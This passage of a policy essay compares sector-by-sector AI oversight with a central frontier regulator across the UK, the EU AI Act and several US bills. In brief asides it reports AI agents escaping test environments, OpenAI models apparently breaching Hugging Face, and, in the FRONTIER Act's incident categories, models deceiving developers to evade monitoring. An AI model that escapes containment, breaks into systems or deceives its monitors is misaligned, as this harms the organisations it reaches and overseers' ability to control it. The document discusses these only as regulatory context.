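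Data protection law can still be hard to apply to AI models. William Malcolm of the ICO pointed out that people have a right to have their personal data deleted, but a company may be unable to delete one person's data from a trained model. Regulators then have to decide whether a filter on the model's answers is good enough. He also accepted that there were legitimate open questions about regulating models in general, beyond the use of personal data.

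Some gaps in oversight are deliberate. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he knew of no British body with power over misinformation that is legal, because Parliament had decided to leave it out of the Online Safety Act except where it harms children. Creating an AI regulator would not close that gap unless Parliament also decided to regulate that content. Defenders of sector oversight can fairly say that their opponents sometimes blame the number of regulators for Parliament's choices.

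Other gaps are accidental, and Narayan cited one as evidence that they can be fixed within the existing system. Ministers had noticed that the Online Safety Act might not cover AI chatbots that neither connect users with each other nor search the live web, so they sought powers in another bill to bring these chatbots under the Act. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, then asked Narayan whether anyone had completed the review of gaps in AI regulation that MPs had requested in 2023. He said he had not seen a review covering all AI. He expected regulators to examine their own rules, but could not say whether those outside his department had done so.

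A weakness of the sector approach is that nobody is responsible for finding gaps between regulators' remits, though each regulator can look for gaps in its own. Ministers could answer much of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' criticism of patchy law by ordering and publishing a proper review, without creating a new regulator.

Existing law sometimes applies to the model itself. Narayan told the same Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing that developers would face a distinct criminal liability over models that can create child sexual abuse material. That liability is based on what a model can do, and it applies before anyone has used the model. The government evidently accepts this kind of rule when the harm is grave enough, which makes it harder to object on principle to a similar rule about biological weapons.

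Ministers have also exaggerated what existing law does. At Labour's 2026 conference, Narayan said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this was an overstatement. Developers may train models on material they own or have licensed. If they use other material, the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the copyright holder. Breese also describes how the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, then dropped that part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law can get creators paid, but it is a poor way to control dangerous models, because companies train most of them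 abroad.

### What the regulators told Parliament

One argument for the sector approach is Breeze's comparison of AI with electricity. Almost everything uses electricity, and no government has a single regulator for all of it. Product-safety officials deal with faulty toasters, and the medicines regulator deals with pacemakers. If AI is similar, Parliament should leave its oversight to the regulators of the industries it affects most. Breeze did not commit to this view or to the rival comparison with medicines.

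The comparison with electricity only partly supports sector oversight. In Britain, many bodies oversee the uses of electricity, but Ofgem, the energy regulator, licenses the companies that generate and distribute it. Operators of nuclear power stations also need permission from a separate nuclear regulator. If frontier developers are like power stations, the comparison supports sector regulators for the uses of AI and a dedicated regulator for its production.

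The comparison with medicines is also flawed, because a drug company proposes a medicine for a particular condition and officials can ask whether it works and whether its side effects are acceptable, while a general-purpose model has no such list of uses. Narayan thought AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet", and defended a system that mostly checks compliance after release. However, a frontier regulator could test for a few specific dangers, such as help with weapons, and leave the rest to others, without having to approve every use.

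The regulators' resources vary greatly. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom employs around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, though Ofcom estimates that about 150,000 services fall under its online safety rules. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Stephenson described this as a 35% cut over the past ten years. In that time the commission has taken on extra duties, such as overseeing gender pay gap reporting by companies. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) puts AISI's annual funding at £80 million, more than four times the commission's budget.

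Malcolm gave no figure for the ICO. He said it could always do more with more money but worked within its budget, and that it was gaining powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Stephenson said the government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before its spending review but never did so with her commission. A government that relies on existing regulators has to fund them, and on this evidence the government was not doing so consistently.

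Stephenson first asked for enough money for the existing regulators to do their work and cooperate. She thought that some areas, such as social security, might need extra regulation. Breeze said that if the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single "super-regulator", but the witnesses were more cautious, and both Breeze and Stephenson called the question a live debate. Regulators also have an interest in keeping their own powers, so even a firmer preference would not settle the matter.

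Ofcom, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the competition regulator already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where they can share knowledge and run joint projects. Breeze thought four members was about right, because a larger group is harder to coordinate. But Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, and ministers wrote to 19, so the forum leaves out most of them, including Stephenson's commission. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, had earlier warned that large technology companies could play regulators off against each other unless they could share information among themselves.

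The witnesses' most awkward admission was that neither the ICO nor the commission can refuse approval to a new AI product. Breeze did not say directly whether Ofcom can, but he welcomed AISI's help because Ofcom has no powers over the models themselves. Three weeks later, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system because of risks in its design. His only clear example was a set of legal conditions for automated decisions about people.

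The lack of a veto is tolerable for many ordinary uses because the harm, unlike that of a pandemic, can be reversed or compensated. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, the bank can reverse the decision and pay compensation, and the regulator can make it fix the software. Where a mistake in ordinary use could kill people, as with a medical device, a sector regulator often has the power to act before any harm occurs.

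### Duplication and delay

A new regulator would operate alongside existing ones. Baroness Lloyd told peers that even a single AI regulator for legal services would risk duplicating existing work and creating uncertainty. A law firm that used AI to draft contracts might have to answer to its professional regulator, the ICO and the new body, and follow three sets of guidance on the same software.

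A new central regulator might also wait a long time for its powers. Lord Harper did not want a repeat of the Online Safety Act, with Parliament still discussing the legislation seven years later while the technology moved on. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over developers of those models more than five years after the proposal.

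How much a new regulator would duplicate the work of existing ones depends on its remit. The single AI regulator that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants would overlap with almost every existing regulator. One that dealt only with frontier developers would overlap with very few, since no British regulator has power over a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons. Duplication is therefore a strong objection to the committee's proposal but a weak one to a regulator for frontier developers alone.

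Delay is a general problem that also affects existing regulators. Stephenson said that the authorities had first used live facial recognition in 2016, and the government was only now looking into regulating it. Ministers also needed new legislation to deal with chatbots. In 2023, by contrast, the government set up AISI and had it testing models within months, because the institute needed no legal powers. Giving powers to AISI or another existing body would probably take Parliament less time than creating a new one. Narayan told the committee in February that he saw no reason to change AISI's design, since it already had better access to unreleased models than any comparable body in the world.

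### Defending the places where harm would occur

The arguments so far barely address deliberate attacks, such as one on a water company. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take up this problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society profoundly but gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control of it. They think governments should prepare for possible disasters mainly by building *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

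Their argument builds on their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Suppose someone asks a model to write a persuasive email from a company to its customers. The email might be ordinary marketing, or it might be phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords. The text can be identical in both cases, because it becomes an attack only when the sender adds a malicious link, which the model has no access to. The developer therefore can't train the model to refuse criminals without also refusing honest users.

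Email providers are better placed than model developers to stop phishing, because their filters can examine the link, the sender's address and the number of people who received the same message. Web browsers can also warn users before they open a fraudulent page. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong at these later stages. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse.

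"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts resilience with *nonproliferation*, which means trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, for example through licensing or limits on open-weight models. It argues that such limits are unlikely to last, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling and one uncooperative country could defeat the whole effort. Limits could also make society more fragile. If a few companies supplied all the powerful models, a single flaw could affect every hospital and bank that relied on them, and defenders would have fewer tools. Better defences are worth having even if AI turns out less dangerous than people fear, because a hospital that secures its network is also safer from human hackers.

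Strengthening the defenses of likely targets is a serious answer to the worry about public-safety risks. It also deals better with open-weight models than most proposals for a central regulator, since a stronger network protects a water company even against a model that nobody can withdraw. Sector regulators would have a clear role because they already have authority over the water companies, hospitals and banks that need protecting.

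The British government has adopted much of this approach. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It will also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and will require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

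The same announcement shows how hard it is to defend everything. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had recently suffered a cyberattack, and the Prime Minister said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The bill's new rules did not yet cover government services, and ministers promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should. Resilience requires thousands of organisations, some with old software and little money, to improve their defences, and an attacker needs to find only one that has not.

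Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can use AI too, and tools for finding software flaws have generally helped defenders more than attackers. A software company can search its own code before release and fix what it finds. Whether defenders keep this advantage depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that he worried about offenders automating faster than defenders. The later jump in reports of AI-assisted attacks, which Burnham described in November, fits that worry. It is weak evidence, though, because it measures reports rather than successful attacks, and organisations may have become better at recognising when attackers use AI.

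Cyberattacks are also the easiest threat to build resilience against, since a company can often install a software fix within days. Defences against a new disease take longer. DNA suppliers can screen orders and governments can stockpile protective equipment, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. If an AI system escapes human control, the weak point may be the developer's own safeguards. When AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, better defences at the organisations they reached would have limited the damage, but preventing it would have required better containment at the developers, which no sector regulator oversees.

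Defenders also need warning. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that its model Mythos was much better at cyberattacks than earlier ones, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre studied it and published their findings, and the government gave further guidance to businesses and regulators. Lloyd told the Lords that this showed the system working. It did work, but it depended on the developer announcing what its model could do and letting AISI examine it. A law requiring all frontier developers to provide this information would strengthen resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour reporting rules that would give governments better evidence about AI's risks. Their argument is much stronger against licensing than against a public body that can demand information.

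### What ministers have said since September

The government's position has become harder to describe as simply leaving AI to sector regulators. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Later that month Burnham told the United Nations that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Narayan said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

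According to Business Quarter, the government's 20 November reply to the human rights committee emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Burnham acknowledged to MPs that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI. According to Byrne's transcript, he also said that some people in the AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene.

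On 6 December, Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing and warned that Britain could lose access to foreign models it might need to defend itself. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, Business Quarter reports.

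Reynolds may be right about access, but his argument differs from the one Lloyd made in June. Lloyd said that existing regulators understand their sectors and can deal with AI there, while Reynolds said that a country with little frontier development of its own has limited power over frontier developers. If sector regulators could handle the dangers of frontier models, Burnham would not need an international agreement about them. Ministers now rely on existing regulators for the uses of AI, and on voluntary testing and diplomacy for the models.

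### The argument in the United States

American opponents of new regulation often make a more general case for restraint. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Congress should pass light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. He notes that heavier legislation would have to survive a presidential veto. Because this argument is about how much to regulate, someone who accepts it could still prefer a single federal regulator with a light touch to a dozen strict sector regulators.

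Lorica is closer to the sector position, and more useful because he says where it gets difficult. He says he thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new regulation, but he finds some proposals practical in principle, such as requiring developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. He then asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model was safe enough for that work. An aviation or banking regulator could not easily answer, because the work happens entirely inside an AI company. The United States has long divided oversight of biotechnology among existing agencies, but that is easier for a product with a recognisable use, such as a genetically modified crop.

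Congress is now considering proposals for a central regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a new regulator within the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before release, which they say would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration says it wants light-touch regulation, but it has already gone beyond what the sector approach would allow.

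## The case for dividing the work between a central body and sector regulators

Requiring frontier developers to hire outside auditors does not reduce the powers of hospital or bank regulators, so many people want both a central body and sector regulators. The central body would oversee frontier developers and their models, sector regulators would oversee how deployers use those models, and they would share what they learned with each other.

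A central body would test how well the Californian model that a British hospital, a bank and a software firm all use can find security holes, and check how well its developer guards its files against theft. The medicines regulator would still decide whether the hospital's diagnostic software was good enough for patients. If the central body found that a new version of the model was much better at breaking into industrial machinery, it would warn the water regulator, which could make water companies repair their systems before the release. If the model started inventing test results after an update, hospitals would probably notice first. The medicines regulator would then tell the central body, which could find out whether the fault affected other customers.

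Most proposals give the least attention to how the central body and sector regulators would share information, but the division of work depends on it. A sector regulator cannot see what happens inside an AI developer, and a central body sees little of what happens in a hospital. If they don't share information, neither will see the whole problem.

Dividing the work would not resolve every complaint about AI. A central body that monitors a handful of developers would do little for people who can't find out whether AI played a part in a decision about them. Those people would still depend on sector regulators having enough money and legal power.

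### Where a central office could sit

In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, drafted a short memo, *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, on where the United States might put a new AI authority. The memo starts from the principle that government should regulate AI by sector and outcome, concentrating on uses with large consequences, good or bad. The authority would set the requirements for identifying such uses across government and review individual AI tools case by case, or help other agencies do both.

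The memo considers three places to put the central body. An office attached to the White House would give agencies a neutral place to settle their differences, but it could not regulate anyone and would have little influence over independent agencies. An office inside an existing department would cost less than a new agency and could use the department's legal powers. But it might also adopt the department's narrow outlook, and struggle when an AI tool fell under another agency's authority. A standalone agency would gather expertise in one place and catch problems that fall between other agencies' responsibilities. But it would be slow and expensive to set up, might have trouble finding staff, and could take decisions away from people who know the sectors.

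SCSP also compares ways to staff the authority. Permanent employees have fewer conflicts of interest but cost more. Fellows on loan from companies and universities bring current knowledge, though a company may hesitate to show its product to someone who could soon work for a competitor. Outside contractors are cheaper still, but there may not be enough of them. The last option is a government-funded research centre that supplies the analysts.

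SCSP's authority would classify AI by use, whereas most later proposals for a central body classify it by model or developer. The difference matters for public-safety risks because people planning an attack will not submit that use for review. The memo is a better guide to institutions than to what they should regulate.

### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act applies one set of rules to general-purpose models and another to the systems that companies build for particular purposes.

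Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that their effects could spread widely. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks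 they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties on models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and, if those don't settle the matter, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The evaluation can include access to the source code. If it raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce that risk. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, however small the company's turnover, and the Commission can also fine a company for refusing to hand over information. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

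National authorities keep most of the responsibility for AI systems. Under the Act, the authorities that already check the safety of medical devices, machinery and toys generally oversee the AI inside those products too. Financial supervisors oversee AI that banks use to provide financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, oversee high-risk systems that the police and border officials use. If the Californian company sold its model in France, the AI Office would oversee the company, while French authorities would oversee the hospital's diagnostic software and the bank's loan screening.

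The Act also gives national authorities a way to get information about the model underneath a product. If an authority can't finish investigating diagnostic software, for example, because it lacks access to details of the model, it can ask the AI Office, which can use its own powers to obtain them. When one company makes both the model and the product, as with a developer's own chatbot, the AI Office can supervise the product too.

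So a legislature can write a workable division into law, including a rule for some of the awkward cases. Four months of enforcement is too short to tell whether the authorities will cooperate well. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern what happened during the companies' own tests, so they show little about how well it works with sector regulators.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before the US Congress would make a similar division. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July 2026. Two more members from each party sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

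The bill grew out of a much longer draft from June, the Great American AI Act. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the draft would have given CAISI, the government's existing model-testing centre, a firm basis in law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that CAISI would also have run a system of independent audits. The July bill instead gives the central role to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint.

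The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), increases a developer's duties with its size:

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, and report on risks from internal use |
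| Very large frontier | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed body to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

Most of these duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad financial advice would not qualify, however much they lost in total, and sector regulators and the courts would deal with it.

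A developer would have to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Such incidents include the theft of a model's files, loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Members of the public could also submit reports, but the Under Secretary would not have to review all of them, as it would with reports from developers.

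The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an *imminent* catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew it. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the provisional order, and could challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

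If the bill had been in force when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control within three days. The Secretary might not have been able to suspend the models, because that would have required showing a present or impending risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. But an early report would still have let officials investigate and warn other possible targets.

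The bill would leave regulation of AI use largely unchanged. States could still apply consumer, civil rights, privacy and criminal law to deployers and users, protect children from AI systems, and decide which AI their own agencies buy. Federal sector agencies would also keep their existing powers, except that no other federal body, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk outside the bill's procedure, even under a law written for another purpose.

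The bill does much less than the EU's Act to get information to sector regulators. Developers' reports go to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general can choose to receive some of them. The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to tell the Food and Drug Administration or a banking supervisor about a fault that affects hospitals or banks, but it does require the Under Secretary to limit access to incident reports to personnel with a specific need to know. Secrecy is sensible when a report describes how to get around a model's safeguards, but Congress could add a duty to warn the agencies whose industries are at risk.

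### Private checkers with a public licence

Very large developers must hire an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. Using IVOs gets around the government's difficulty in hiring specialists, since a private body can set its own salaries.

An IVO does a harder job than the auditor that large developers must hire. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the auditor checks whether a company complies with its chosen safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the company's safety practices are adequate. A developer with a weak framework could pass the audit every year by following it.

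To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it will use. It then gets access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, including records about models that only the developer's employees use. At least every six months, it must report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't withhold bad findings.

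The developer has 14 days to reply with what it has done or will do about any recommendations. The IVO then has a week to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. The developer must also publish the report, with redactions. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report the change. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

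The bill is weak on what happens after the 30 days. The developer must describe its response, but the bill doesn't plainly oblige it to follow the IVO's advice. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but specifies little of their content. An emergency order would not be available if a developer's defences against theft were poor but no disaster was imminent.

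Trahan's revisions of 19 November 2026 provide for corrective orders and an Office of AI Security. The orders would give officials an option between publishing an unfavorable report and shutting a model down. Bank supervisors often use such intermediate measures.

An IVO would also have to apply a difficult standard. Under the bill, a developer's safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that might speed up cancer research could therefore pass with a higher risk of catastrophe than one that writes advertisements. Comparing benefits and risks is reasonable in principle, but the IVO would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened and weigh it against benefits that the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

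An IVO that does its job badly would face fairly mild consequences. It would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The main penalty would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO approved prove inadequate, unless the IVO had recommended the right corrections and the developer ignored them. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, but it also means that officials have to supervise the IVOs.

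### Other bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act has the same broad aim as the FRONTIER Act but leaves states more freedom. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November. It includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that present a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy said the bill would have outsiders check developers' work. The sponsors released a full draft on 2 December, the Targeted News Service reported.

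Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger protections. Rep. Jay Obernolte wants a uniform standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk to avoid a patchwork of state rules, his office said when introducing the FRONTIER Act. Both bills envisage a central federal role, but they differ on whether states should also regulate the same developers.

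In October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's bill would make the government go to court first. That protects companies better against an abusive government but would slow the response in an emergency. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic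 said that this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

Two other bills would put the central power outside the Commerce Department. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order emergency action against AI that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to an Energy Department testing programme before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). This is closer than the FRONTIER Act to how governments regulate new medicines.

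*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes dividing the central body's work among several agencies. The national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define levels of danger for AI and the safeguards each level requires, modelled on how the United States classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. Dividing the work this way would use each agency's knowledge of its own hazard, which a new office in the Commerce Department would lack. Disagreements between the agencies could slow the work, although the proposal gives them only six months to publish the levels.

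Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each developer identifies its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups objected to that kind of arrangement in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

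### State offices and a comparison of the designs

California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 sends incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and lets the attorney general sue for penalties. New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and also leaves court action to the attorney general. Neither office approves models before release.

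New York has chosen an odd mixture of the two approaches, because its office for frontier developers will be inside a sector regulator. This may work well if the regulator's experience of supervising companies is more useful than knowledge of AI, which it can gain by hiring.

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names all three state laws as targets of the Act's clause overriding state rules. The state offices would lose much of their role, though state attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

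The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Strongest power | When it can be used | Who tests or checks models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When the AI Office finds a breach or serious risk | Developers; the AI Office or its experts can test too |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Suspend development, release or internal use | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Developers; licensed IVOs check the largest |
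| SAFE AI Act outline | Stop a dangerous model | When the danger is serious and immediate | Developers; outsiders check their work |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Ask a court to block a model | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Evaluators without a licence |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Keep an untested model off the market | Before release | An Energy Department programme |
| California and New York laws | Seek penalties in court | After a breach | Developers |

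Of these designs, only Hawley and Blumenthal's bill makes developers wait for government testing before every release. The others require developers to prepare in advance and reserve the strongest government action for a breach or a serious danger. They are therefore easier to defend against the charge that they would stifle useful products, but they depend on somebody noticing the danger in time.

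### Disputed boundaries

Dividing regulation by model and use gets harder when someone changes the model. Suppose a small medical company downloads an open-weight frontier model and retrains it on patients' records. Regulators would have to decide whether the company is still a deployer or has become a developer. The Commission's guidelines treat it as the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most small companies would fall well below that. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later changes, but doesn't make clear whether a company that made only the later changes becomes a frontier developer.

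State laws raise a similar problem. The FRONTIER Act lets states regulate deployers as long as they put no new obligations on developers over how they train, test or release models. A state might forbid hospitals to buy a model unless its developer has published certain test results. The rule would formally bind only hospitals, but it would pressure the developer to run the tests. If the tests concerned the accuracy of diagnoses, the state would have a good case that it was regulating medicine. If they concerned help with weapons, a court might conclude that the state was trying to regulate the developer through its customers.

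Serious incidents can also fall under more than one body. When an AI agent breaks into a water company's network, the water regulator is responsible for the security failure and the central body for the out-of-control model. It is much better for both to respond than for neither to. The water regulator should get the company to secure its network, and the central body should find out why the agent escaped, without either waiting for the other. But the law needs to specify who can order the model's suspension, and Congress has yet to decide between the Commerce and Homeland Security departments.

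Disputes of this kind are a drawback of dividing the work, but leaving everything to sector regulators also creates boundaries, as Britain's trouble with chatbots and online safety law showed. A single regulator for all AI would create them too.

### Duplicated demands on companies

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to satisfy an auditor, an IVO and the Under Secretary. It would also have to publish a report with each new model and send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. If it operated in Europe, it would also have to deal with the AI Office. One serious incident could require several reports in different formats, just when the company's security staff needed to focus on the incident itself.

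Companies with at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years can afford the paperwork, but the public could suffer if engineers and regulators spend their time on forms instead of on the incident. Regulators could agree on a common incident form, which would cost little, and forward reports to each other.

Smaller companies that buy the models could gain from a central body. A hospital's software supplier may have to persuade several customers and a medicines regulator that the underlying model is reliable. If a central body or an IVO had already checked how well the model resists attack, the supplier could rely on those results and concentrate on showing that the software diagnoses patients correctly. But the supplier would need to see at least some of the results, and the FRONTIER Act lets developers redact the published reports and exempts the government's copies from freedom of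 information requests.

Overriding state law is the other way to cut duplication, and it caused the largest dispute over the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have suspended certain state AI laws for three years and met immediate resistance. The sponsors then narrowed the clause to the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal bill covers, and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected, now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The narrower clause fits a division of the work much better, because a state law about children or privacy does not duplicate a federal check for weapons risks. States would still be worse off if the federal government took over their work on frontier risk and then did it poorly.

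### Offices that exist mainly on paper

The FRONTIER Act's most important official is an Under Secretary, a post the bill creates in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model is large enough to need a new report. The Under Secretary would also have to set up systems for receiving confidential reports. The bill as introduced provides no budget or special hiring powers for this work. The Under Secretary could charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

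Trahan's proposed Office of AI Security would give Congress an institution to fund, but creating it would not supply staff who can tell whether a developer's tests are any good. SCSP warned in 2023 that a new agency might struggle to find such people.

The private checkers may not appear on time either. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, criticised OpenAI's plan for a federal framework with similar features. The institute's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The same problem affects the FRONTIER Act, which allows the Under Secretary to license an IVO only after finding every part of the IVO's plan adequate to ensure that models meet the bill's safety standard. The Under Secretary might conclude that no applicant can yet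 show this, or might grant licences without adequate proof to get the system running.

Very large developers would have one year to hire an IVO, starting when the first IVO with room for a client receives its licence. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, that year would never start and the developers would have no duty to hire one. Congress could guard against this by having government testers do the work until such an IVO is licensed.

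Employees could also provide warnings from the new office's first day. The June draft protected whistleblowers across the AI industry, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not. An engineer could lose their job for sending the Under Secretary a confidential report about a dangerous model. Restoring the protection would cost the government very little, and it would help most while the office had few experts of its own.

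## Whether the danger lies in the model or in how it is used

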